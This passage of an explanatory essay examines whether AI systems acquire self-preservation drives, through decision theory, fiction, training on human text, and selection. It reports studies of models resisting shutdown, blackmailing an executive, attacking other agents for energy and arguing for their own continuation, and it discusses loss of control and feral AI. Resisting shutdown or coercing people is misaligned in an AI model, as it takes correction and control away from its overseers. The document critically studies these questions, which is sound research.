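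Gallow denies that this tendency to prefer more possible choices later amounts to self-preservation, because it can conflict with staying alive. In his counterexample, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game and leaves her alive, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one of her plans takes the safe option immediately, so most begin with roulette. Gallow shows that if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play.

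Gallow finds better support for Bostrom's claim that agents tend to preserve their goals. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between outcomes A and B, or change them in a way that will certainly make her choose A. There are three possible results: A with her present desires, B with her present desires, and A with changed desires. She keeps her desires if one of the first two is best by her present standards. If the three are independent and equally likely to be best, she has a two in three chance of keeping them. She may therefore resist a shutdown if she expects people to use it to change what she wants.

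These calculations assume that desires are random, an assumption Bales and colleagues criticise. Developers' intentions, training methods and technical limits will restrict the goals of real systems. This weakens both Gallow's negative results and the use of the theorems as forecasts. Even if most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, we don't know whether developers will produce one of those or an exception, and a large share of possible goals may be irrelevant to anything people would build.

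The coffee robot doesn't have this problem because its goal is specified, but what it has reason to do depends on the details of the task. Gallow's example is an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to gather resources or invent new technology, because that would delay the delivery. It may still have a reason to avoid being shut down on the way home, if it can do so quickly enough.

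Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how the theorems bear on the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. That claim requires much more than a tendency to keep options open. In a model with two rooms, an agent gains "power" by walking down the corridor, and nobody loses any. To infer a threat, we would also need to know what real agents want, whether people stand in their way, and what the agents would lose through resistance. The formal results do answer the objection that only a habit of treating machines like people could lead anyone to expect them to avoid shutdown, but they don't show how likely a particular system is to do so.

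### Menezes's inert superintelligence

The argument so far takes the agent's goal as fixed. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) argues that a designed superintelligence would sooner or later rewrite its goal and then stop acting. He expects a desire to keep existing only in systems that are part of an evolutionary process.

His example is a program that solves a sliding puzzle, in which eight numbered blocks and a gap fill a three-by-three grid. The program tries to reach the state with the highest utility:

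u = 100 − n if the blocks are in order, and −n otherwise

Here n is the number of steps taken so far. If the program can solve the puzzle in two steps, the highest utility it can reach is 98. Suppose the program can also replace this function with one that gives every state infinite utility. Infinity is more than 98, so Menezes concludes that the program will make the replacement. Every state then has the same utility, so the program has no reason to move another block.

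He argues that designers couldn't prevent this, because a superintelligence could by definition defeat any protection people devised. Better protection might even make things worse, because the longer the system takes to reach its own utility function, the more time it has to start an evolutionary process whose members would want to persist.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the main reply to Menezes's paper, although the talk came first. An agent uses its current utility function to decide whether to change it. If the puzzle program spends one step rewriting its function and leaves the blocks out of order, its current function values that outcome at −1, compared with 98 for solving the puzzle. The infinite utility would come from a function the program doesn't yet have, so it doesn't affect the decision. A superintelligence might therefore be able to defeat the protection around its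 utility function easily but have no reason to.

The right answer depends on how the agent scores possible futures. Menezes's agent ranks each future by the number that its utility function would produce in that future, so it has a strong reason to change the function. Omohundro's agent ranks futures with its present function. Omohundro accepts that some designs would be vulnerable, such as a chess robot whose goal is to make an internal count of its wins as high as possible, because it can raise the count without playing. Changing the count would not help a robot whose goal is to win games in the world.

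It isn't obvious which kind of agent training would produce. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that if learners always came to pursue reward, a learning process could force a person to become a drug addict. A person who foresees that a drug would be intensely rewarding may avoid it for that reason. An agent trained on reward might likewise understand how to produce unlimited reward and choose not to. But an agent that did value a high count might also protect itself to keep the count high. Menezes avoids this only because his replacement function gives every state the same utility, including states in which the agent no longer exists.

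Under Omohundro's reply, an agent can still change its goals when its present goals favour the change. A system facing destruction might accept new goals that keep part of its original ones, because by its present standards this is better than losing everything. He also mentions an agent that adopts a desire for revenge and lets others see it, so that they are afraid to attack.

Menezes is partly right about evolved systems, because selection would remove a lineage that stopped doing anything if survival and copying required effort. But Menezes calls persistence the "implicit utility function" of evolved systems, and then predicts that an evolved superintelligence would put persistence above every other concern. That doesn't follow, since the programs in Tierra persisted as lineages without representing persistence.

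The line between designed and evolved systems is also less sharp than Menezes's argument requires. If a company deletes designed systems that stop working and copies those that keep working, the company is a selector. Menezes acknowledges a similar difficulty with artificial evolution, where programs persist by solving problems that people have set.

### Shutdown tests of language models

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit organisation that studies AI risks, reported that OpenAI's o3 model prevented its own shutdown during a task in 79 of 100 runs. Even with instructions to allow the shutdown, the model prevented it in 7 of 100. A model that treated the task as more important than the shutdown would have behaved in the same way, though many people took the results as evidence of a survival instinct.

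Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested that explanation in a follow-up the same year. The original instructions had told the models to complete the tasks and to allow a shutdown, without making clear which took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, resistance fell to zero in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in o3. If a strong desire to survive had caused the resistance, a clearer instruction should not have removed it so easily, although a weaker desire could have given way to the models' tendency to obey.

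Ambiguity may not explain every case. Palisade later reported that some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told not to. Resistance varied a great deal between models and with the wording and position of the instruction, which makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to one stable goal. Models may also have learned from human text to talk and act as if they wanted to survive.

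A more informative shutdown test would separate the model's survival from the completion of its task. Researchers could announce a shutdown after the work was finished, or give the remaining work to a more capable model that would start only once the first had stopped. A model that, like the coffee robot, protected itself only to complete its task should accept the shutdown in the first case and prefer it in the second. If the instructions were clear and the model still resisted, the task could not explain its resistance.

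## Self-interested machines in fiction and in models trained on human text

In the *Terminator* films, a defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war to save itself. According to *Terminator 2* (1991), the military gives Skynet control of its strategic weapons, and Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

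This explains how Skynet became capable and why it was in danger, but not why it minded being switched off. One more line of dialogue could have given a reason, such as that Skynet needed to stay on to defend the country, or that the military had trained it to survive enemy attacks. The first film (1984) explains even less. A soldier says that the network got smart and then saw all people as a threat.

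### Why stories leave out the cause

Audiences may not notice the gap because every intelligent being they know wants to live. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that human intelligence comes with goals such as dominating rivals and gathering resources because it evolved through natural selection, a competitive process. People then mistake these goals for part of intelligence itself. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun similarly argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct, and that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do.

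This seems right about audiences but is less reliable as a prediction about machines. A machine that never evolved may still protect itself to complete a task, or may copy the behaviour of creatures that did evolve.

Plots also need opponents. A computer that works until someone unplugs it can't fill that role, and a film can establish fear of death as a motive in seconds. The machines people remember from stories are therefore a biased sample even of the machines writers have imagined.

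Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how cultures portray AI, offer another explanation. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), they surveyed about 300 works and sorted their themes into four pairs, each with a hope and a matching fear. In one pair, dominance and uprising, people hope for machines powerful enough to defeat their enemies and fear that the same machines will turn on them. Dihal has also compared robot uprisings in fiction with slave revolts. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. If a robot in a story stands for an enslaved person, it is no surprise that it wants to be free, but the story then gives us no reason to expect the same wish in a machine.

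*Culture in the Code* (2026) points out that fiction has a tradition of obedient machines, such as *Star Trek*'s Data and *Star Wars*' C-3PO, as well as rebellious ones such as Skynet and HAL. It traces Silicon Valley's ideas about AI mostly to English-language science fiction from the mid-twentieth century, which is a narrow source.

### Stories that supply a cause

Some writers did explain where a machine's self-protection came from. Samuel Butler was early to apply natural selection to machines. In "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he predicted that machines would become the dominant form of life and treat people much as people treat horses and dogs. The letter relies mainly on an analogy between the improvement of machines and the evolution of animals.

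Butler gave a clearer mechanism in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Machines can't breed by themselves, but neither can red clover, which needs bumblebees. People do for machines what bees do for clover. Machines can't compete with each other either, so people compete on their behalf. Anyone who stops encouraging good machines and destroying bad ones falls behind rivals who continue. People are therefore the selector, although no one chooses the overall result. Butler's machines also need no desire to rule, and in the letter he imagines them as free of jealousy and greed.

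Stanisław Lem imagined machines evolving without people in *The Invincible* (1964). A spaceship's crew finds a planet where clouds of tiny metal "flies" have killed the crew of an earlier ship. The ship's biologist suggests that the flies descend from robots that alien visitors left behind millions of years ago. The robots could repair and copy themselves, and they competed for energy. Much more powerful machines were outlasted by small, simple ones that ran on sunlight and gathered into swarms when threatened. A single fly can do almost nothing, and the swarm doesn't hate anyone. As in Tierra, selection has produced effective defences in things that don't plan to survive.

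In Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" (2008), a rich entrepreneur breeds minds in a simulated world on an extremely fast computer. He controls the conditions and intervenes to steer the creatures towards intelligence, hoping that they will solve problems for him. He selects for ability and assumes that they will also cooperate. They become intelligent, work out their situation and escape into a universe of their own.

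Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) starts with artificial workers that don't care whether they live. One of the company's managers says that grass has a stronger will to live than they do. Čapek then gives several reasons for the change:

- Dr Gall, who runs the company's research, wants the Robots to feel pain because they damage themselves without noticing. He wants this for technical reasons, and he admits that it won't make them happier.
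- Helena, a visitor who stays and marries the director, persuades Gall to make the Robots more like people. He secretly changes the temperament of a few hundred of them.
- Gall gives a Robot called Radius an unusually good brain, and Helena has him placed in the library so that he can read everything. Radius decides that he wants to be a master over others.

After Čapek's Robots have killed almost everyone, the last man alive asks them why. They answer that anyone who wants to be like people has to kill and rule, and tell him to read history. Čapek doesn't settle which cause mattered most, and Gall's colleagues doubt that the few Robots he altered could have made a difference.

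HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a mixed case. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel (1968), HAL has orders to hide the purpose of the mission from two of the astronauts. The conflict between these orders and his commitment to the truth makes him unstable, and he begins to make mistakes. When the astronauts discuss disconnecting him, he has an instrumental reason to resist, because his orders are to continue the mission alone if necessary. Clarke adds that HAL regards disconnection as death because he has never slept and doesn't know that he could wake up again. This explains why HAL thinks disconnection is permanent, but not why he fears it.

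### Learning self-concern from text

Radius's time in the library resembles the way a language model learns. During *pretraining*, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word. A computer then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.

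Suppose the training text contains many scenes in which someone threatens a character's life, and in 95% of them the next word begins the character's attempt to stay alive. A model that gives such an attempt a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69, while one that gives it 95% has an average loss of about 0.20, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the model to predict attempts to survive as often as they occur in the text.

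The model's own survival plays no part in this calculation. Natural selection gave people a fear of death, people wrote about it, and the model learned to continue their writing. If the model later controls a software agent, and the agent's instructions resemble the start of such a scene, the most likely continuation may be for the agent to resist. The agent can do this without having a goal of survival, although training might also produce one.

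Developers train a pretrained model further to make it answer as a helpful assistant, which is called *post-training*. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the proposal that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them. If so, the assistant might pick up traits that nobody meant it to copy from characters in the pretraining text.

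*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this with stories that contain only human characters. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, giving the finished model a little more training, on 6,000 short stories about someone asking for advice. In 100 of the stories, the helper gives good advice until the other person becomes insulting, then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

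In the same research, Kimi-K2.6 acquired a preference that no character had stated. It was trained on stories whose helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested dislike, and it became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. Models also picked up habits more often from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, presumably because the assistant resembles the helpful characters. If this holds for ordinary fiction, Skynet may influence an assistant less than a kind and competent human character who is afraid of dying, though the experiments didn't test fear of death.

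*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tests self-preservation. The researchers trained a model on answers that treat its continued operation as worth protecting, because shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The model then argued for its own continuation in new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and migration. In one, it played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration and argued clearly for keeping itself running, but it neither refused instructions nor deceived anyone. Training had a weaker effect when the answers still recommended continuation but left out the model's personal stake. So a model can generalise a self-protective attitude from text, at least when the training examples focus on that attitude.

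### The Sugarscape-style study

Ordinary pretraining might teach the same attitude without special examples. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for signs of this in eight commercial models. They placed the models in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food.

Each agent lives on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1 and reproducing uses 150. An agent gains 50 units by stepping onto an energy source and dies if it runs out. Agents can also send messages, share energy, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. At every step, the language model receives a description of the agent's surroundings and chooses the agent's action. The instructions explain these rules without telling the agent to survive.

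In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. The researchers ran it with the usual instructions and again with one extra sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps and warned that the route crossed poison that would soon kill it.

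| Model | Attacked, usual instructions | Attacked, "game" instructions | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% |

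When the route was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini fetched the treasure in all trials. Before one attack in the two-agent experiment, the attacker apologized to its victim and said it needed energy to survive.

Masumori and Ikegami call these results evidence of survival instincts that the models absorbed from human text, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. This conclusion calls for more caution, partly because the samples were probably small. They don't state how many trials they ran, but all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the reported spreads fit six trials per condition. With six trials, GPT-4o's drop from 83.3% to 16.7% would be a drop from five attacks to one. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8% of the time.

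The two experiments also give conflicting results about which models have the instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3% of trials, yet it usually refused to cross the poison. A model with a single drive to survive should have shown it in both experiments.

Refusing to cross the poison may not have made agents less likely to complete the task. Agents run by the models that always obeyed moved about 7 steps north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that expected to die on the way had no reason to cross, whether or not it cared about living.

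The instructions also gave the models a strong hint by stating that agents die without energy and can kill for it, and in most of the experiments they provided no other goal. A model that continues this text sensibly will talk about gathering energy and staying alive. The researchers found that softer wording than "attack and kill" gave similar results, but they couldn't test whether the behavior came from training on human text, because they had no comparable model trained on different text.

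### Experiments on text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, made that kind of comparison for text about AI. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from unfiltered text plus about 1% artificial documents. One model's added documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

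The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable option and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Of these scenarios, 2,671 came from articles, and the researchers had based the artificial documents on them. The other 1,503 came from textbook material and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
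|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Without text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices on both sets, so ordinary writing about AI probably contributes to them. But the filter also removed friendly and technical writing, so the result doesn't show that frightening stories in particular are responsible. Adding documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the scenarios they described and none on the others. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned option 50% of the time, so the change from 45% to 51% looks as much like a loss of good judgement as a new preference for bad behaviour.

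Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition because of the cost. Their scores also combine self-preservation with deception, flattery and other faults, so we can't tell from them how much each type of text affected self-preservation alone.

After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

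OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about misaligned AI. A third copy got neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

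The copies differed in the expected direction on scenarios like those in the documents, though by less than the smaller models did. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the two copies that had read about AI scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. One exception was a blackmail test, where the copy that had read about well-behaved AI did better. When the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI's researchers suggest that reading about alignment problems may help a model just by drawing attention to them, however the AI in the documents behaves.

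These results count against the simple theory that every story about a bad machine makes future machines a little worse. They don't rule out a larger effect from human writing as a whole, since all three of OpenAI's copies had already been trained on a great deal of it.

### What Anthropic said about science fiction

In a 2025 test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a model reads a fictional company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs, while Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so in the test.

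Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical version of the same work, that Anthropic's safety training had covered chat but hardly any situations in which the model acts through software tools. They argue that in those situations the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. They say it "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction.

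The researchers give two main pieces of evidence. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was playing a character outside its safety training. They also trained models on artificial stories about AI characters who behave admirably. Misaligned behaviour became less common, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In the best reported mixture, which combined such stories with documents about Claude's intended character, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

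This is good evidence that text can change the behaviour, but it doesn't show which text caused the behaviour. Good stories could reduce blackmail even if the model had learned it from crime novels or from news about office politics. To test whether science fiction is the cause, researchers would need to remove it from the pretraining data, change nothing else, and see whether the blackmail rate fell.

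In a post on X quoted by Euronews (2026), Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Its public summary traces the behaviour to the pretrained model but doesn't mention science fiction. Headlines such as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) made the influence of fiction sound more certain than the technical post does. In October, Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause.

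Researchers also disagree about how well stories work as a remedy. Tice and colleagues tried fiction too, including public-domain novels rewritten to give characters such as Huckleberry Finn a loyal AI companion. These stories helped much less than the team's short documents about AI behaviour in dangerous situations. Kutasov and colleagues got better results with stories, possibly because theirs narrate an AI's reasoning and emotional control and because they trained larger models. They say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

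This question matters to writers who warn about dangerous AI, because their warnings also become training data. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that one more story would add very little to that data, and that AI companies could filter such text out if it turned out to be harmful. The group's scenario, *AI 2027*, inspired one of Tice and colleagues' test questions. The argument seems right about a single story. The 100 stories in *Story Imprinting* had a large effect because the researchers used them in a small, final round of training, whereas they would be a negligible part of a pretraining corpus.

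### Role-play that leads to action

A model that learns self-protection by imitation may only be playing a character who wants to live. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives this view some support. In its experiments, training models to speak as particular characters changed their behaviour a good deal, but internal signs of what they treated as true changed surprisingly little. GPT-4o also made fewer attacks under the "game" instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4 was sensitive to the AI's name. Both results fit this view, since playing a role should depend on cues.

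Some changes in character go deeper. The same researchers looked at *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. In these models, the internal signs shifted well beyond the subject of the training. Training on text can apparently produce anything from a performance to a general change in how a model treats facts. Whether any of this would amount to a real want is a separate dispute.

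Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role play with large language models* that calling the behaviour role-play gives little protection from its consequences. If an agent persuades someone to transfer real money, it hardly helps the victim that the agent was playing a part. Similarly, an agent that copies itself to another computer because a threatened character would do so has still made the copy.

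The reply is right about individual actions, but over a longer period a role and a goal could have different effects. A model that only plays a part may stop when the prompt changes, while a system with a lasting goal of survival would look for ways to pursue it in new settings. However, an agent with a memory can keep its own role going. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, the text that the model continued at each step included the agent's last three notes to itself. One agent's notes repeated almost the same sentences about conserving energy and preparing to reproduce, and the latest added a concern for the "viability" of its colony.

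Models in tests may also try to preserve themselves in order to complete a task. In the blackmail test, models often reasoned that shutdown would stop them from serving American interests, the goal the prompt had given them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) concludes that such tests show a side effect of pursuing goals, not anything like an animal's drive to survive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and rates their evidence as weakly positive, because both relied on artificial crises and gave the models explicit goals. Imitation and instrumental reasoning can also work together, since a model may have learned from human writing that someone with an important mission tries to stay alive to finish it.

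## Whether today's AI systems are bred or evolve on their own

A language model that has picked up self-protective behaviour from human text may pass it on to later models, or developers may train it away. The outcome depends on who or what decides which systems get copied. If people decide, AI systems are in a breeder setting, like dogs and maize. If systems copy themselves and nobody sets a criterion, they are in an ecosystem setting, like the programs in Tierra, and traits that help them spread can become common without anyone's approval.

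### Variation, inheritance and selection in AI development

During training, the competitors are possible settings of one model's weights, and the loss or reward determines which settings remain. A given setting has the same loss whether the company plans to run the model for ten years or delete it tomorrow, so how long the model will exist doesn't affect which settings remain.

Whole models compete later. A company may train several, release one, run thousands of copies of it and withdraw it when a better one is ready. If the company publishes the weights, other people can copy the model, fine-tune it or merge it with another, and publish the result.

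| Stage | What varies | What later versions inherit | What selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weights of one model | The weights from the previous step | Loss or reward |
| Research | Architectures, training methods and data | Designs, code and data | Researchers' tests and judgement |
| Release by a company | Finished models and their instructions | Methods and data, sometimes weights | The company, its customers and regulators |
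| Open weights | Fine-tuned and merged copies | Most of the original's weights | Whoever downloads, copies and runs them |

A trait can spread when a company chooses between finished models, even if the training loss never measured that trait. Suppose a company trains ten versions of an assistant, and one happens to keep users talking. Customers use that version more, so the company bases its next model on it, and the habit carries over.

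However, this kind of selection acts over few generations. A company that replaces its model every six months produces 20 generations in ten years. A trait that brings 5% more copies in each generation would become about 2.7 times as common relative to its rivals in that time. A single training run can make many thousands of adjustments, so it offers much more opportunity to shape a model in detail.

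### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to build good ones. His argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will differ, because armies, companies and individuals want them for different purposes.
2. Later systems will resemble earlier ones. This doesn't require exact copying, since a model that developers train from scratch still inherits something if they reuse an older model's architecture or data.
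3. Some systems will spread more than others, as Google's Chrome browser did when Internet Explorer lost its users.
4. Competition will weaken people's control over which systems spread.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the circumstances in which it favours altruism won't protect people from advanced AI.

The first three are Lewontin's conditions, and AI development meets them easily. The fourth and fifth are harder to establish.

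Hendrycks supports the fourth with a story about delegation. A company's AI writes successful advertisements for a year, so the company stops checking its work. The company later gives the AI vaguer instructions, a bank account and the power to hire people, and rivals have to do the same or fall behind. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, perhaps making hundreds of changes an hour, and the original designers' intentions no longer have much effect.

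For the fifth, he considers the usual biological explanations of altruism, such as kinship and the exchange of favours. AI systems are not our relatives, and systems that surpassed people at everything might gain little from returning our favours.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information to the detriment of others, whatever the system wants. An AI that takes over someone's job can count. This broad definition makes his conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, since a spreadsheet that replaces a clerk is selfish in much the same sense. People would lose control only if the successful systems had more specific traits, such as a tendency to deceive their owners or seek power.

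Hendrycks expects competition to favour those traits because constraints limit what an agent can do. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option a law-abiding agent has, and some extra ones. Suppose breaking a certain rule saves a company $1 million a year and carries a 5% yearly chance of discovery. Breaking it is profitable on average only if the total penalty, including lost customers, is below $20 million. An agent that calculated this perfectly would obey the rule whenever the penalty was higher, so it would earn at least as much on average as the law-abiding agent if others treated the two alike. But customers and insurers might refuse to deal with an agent that obeys only when obedience is profitable. Whether the unscrupulous agent spreads therefore depends on what people can find out and how they respond, not on competition alone.

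### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. In *The Selfish Machine*, their reply to Hendrycks, they deny that meeting these minimal conditions is enough to produce selfishness. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a *Darwinian space*, which works like a graph with several axes. Each evolving population has a position on every axis, including these:

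- how accurately offspring copy their parents,
- how far success depends on an individual's own features and how far on luck,
- how smoothly fitness changes when a trait changes slightly,
- how far reproduction is the job of specialised parts, such as egg and sperm cells.

In the clearest cases of natural selection, copying is accurate but imperfect, and small changes usually have small effects. Other populations are marginal cases. Most computer viruses copy themselves without variation. Empires vary and grow at different rates, but they have no clear offspring.

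Boudry and Friederich place AI well away from the clearest cases of natural selection. Companies borrow techniques from one another, so a model inherits from many sources besides its predecessor. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent designers direct the changes. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, whereas mutations occur regardless of their effects.

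Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI resembles domestic animals. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives a simple test of domestication, which is whether people control an animal's reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because many choose their own mates. Dogs that attack people rarely get to breed, and AI companies similarly have reasons to drop models that customers find dangerous. Boudry and Friederich add that the danger would be grave if superintelligent systems went feral and reproduced without supervision.

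Some of the distance on the graph is less reassuring than it looks, because borrowing and foresight make evolution less like the textbook case but may also make it faster. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection weakens when innovations pass between lineages. But bacteria also exchange genes between lineages, and this helps them evolve antibiotic resistance faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the corresponding worry that an AI system could work out what it needs to copy itself and then find code that does it.

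The argument for domestication therefore depends on who sets the criterion and controls the copying. A breeder who wants docile animals can produce different animals from those that evolve in a forest, but breeding can also produce traits nobody wanted, as it did in the commercial hens that killed their cage-mates.

### What developers select for

Eric Drexler reaches a similar conclusion in *The Resource Frame* (2026), a revision of his 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, by looking at what developers keep at each level. They keep weights that do well on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, training methods that reliably produce useful systems, and data that leads to the behaviour they want. None of these criteria includes a particular system's own survival.

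Animals had to stay alive long enough to reproduce. Their abilities evolved in bodies that maintained themselves, so self-preservation came before everything else. A company, by contrast, can start a model for one job and stop it a minute later without affecting whether the company uses the same weights again. Many applications also combine dozens of models for a short task. Even when copies of a system share what they learn, as a fleet of robots might, the knowledge continues without any individual robot having to last.

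Drexler allows that an AI system could still come to protect itself, perhaps by imitating people or because developers built it to pursue lasting goals. He calls this *contingent* agency because it comes from conditions that people can change. He worries more about systems so good at pleasing people that they could be addictive, like social media feeds optimised for engagement.

He is right that the training loss normally contains no term for survival, but survival can still help a system earn a good score. Suppose customers want an agent that works on a project for a month, and one version restarts itself after crashes and renews its own access to the computers it needs. That version finishes more projects, so the company keeps it and unintentionally selects for persistence. Even if the agent only follows a fixed routine, that routine could get in the way of someone trying to stop it.

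Drexler also points out that he only needs to show that some highly capable designs remain steerable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all capable AI must be dangerous, but not to Hendrycks, who claims that competition will favour other designs.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. *Evolvable AI* concerns AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and it distinguishes breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios.

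Boudry and Friederich had drawn nearly the same distinction, between domestic and feral AI. The disagreement is about how close AI is to becoming feral. Boudry argued in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it is further away than Müller and his co-authors suggest. *PNAS* published a shorter version of his case, along with their reply, in July.

#### Many selectors

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. They think the situation looks more like ecology than husbandry, because anyone can copy and alter a model with open weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. Even if a company selects for docility, a platform that uses its model may select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

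Boudry replies that domestication had no central control either. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made separate, often unconscious choices. They wanted different things, so dogs became very different from one another. He likewise expects a variety of users to make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish. An AI that criminals breed for attacks may do great harm, but it still serves human purposes, just as an addictive cigarette serves the purposes of a tobacco company.

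Variety protects people only where their preferences differ. Suppose half of all users prefer blunt assistants and half prefer gentle ones, and each group uses the kind it prefers 10% more. The two preferences cancel out, so neither style spreads. But suppose both groups also use an assistant 5% more when it discourages them from leaving. That habit spreads in both groups, though nobody asked for it, because no opposite preference offsets it.

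Open weights also make mistakes harder to undo. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can shut down every copy, but it can't recall weights that strangers have downloaded. People still do the copying, so this is still breeding, but there are many breeders and none of them can eliminate a bad lineage alone.

#### Judging only by behaviour

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this carries some risk but says that breeders have always worked this way, and that they bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

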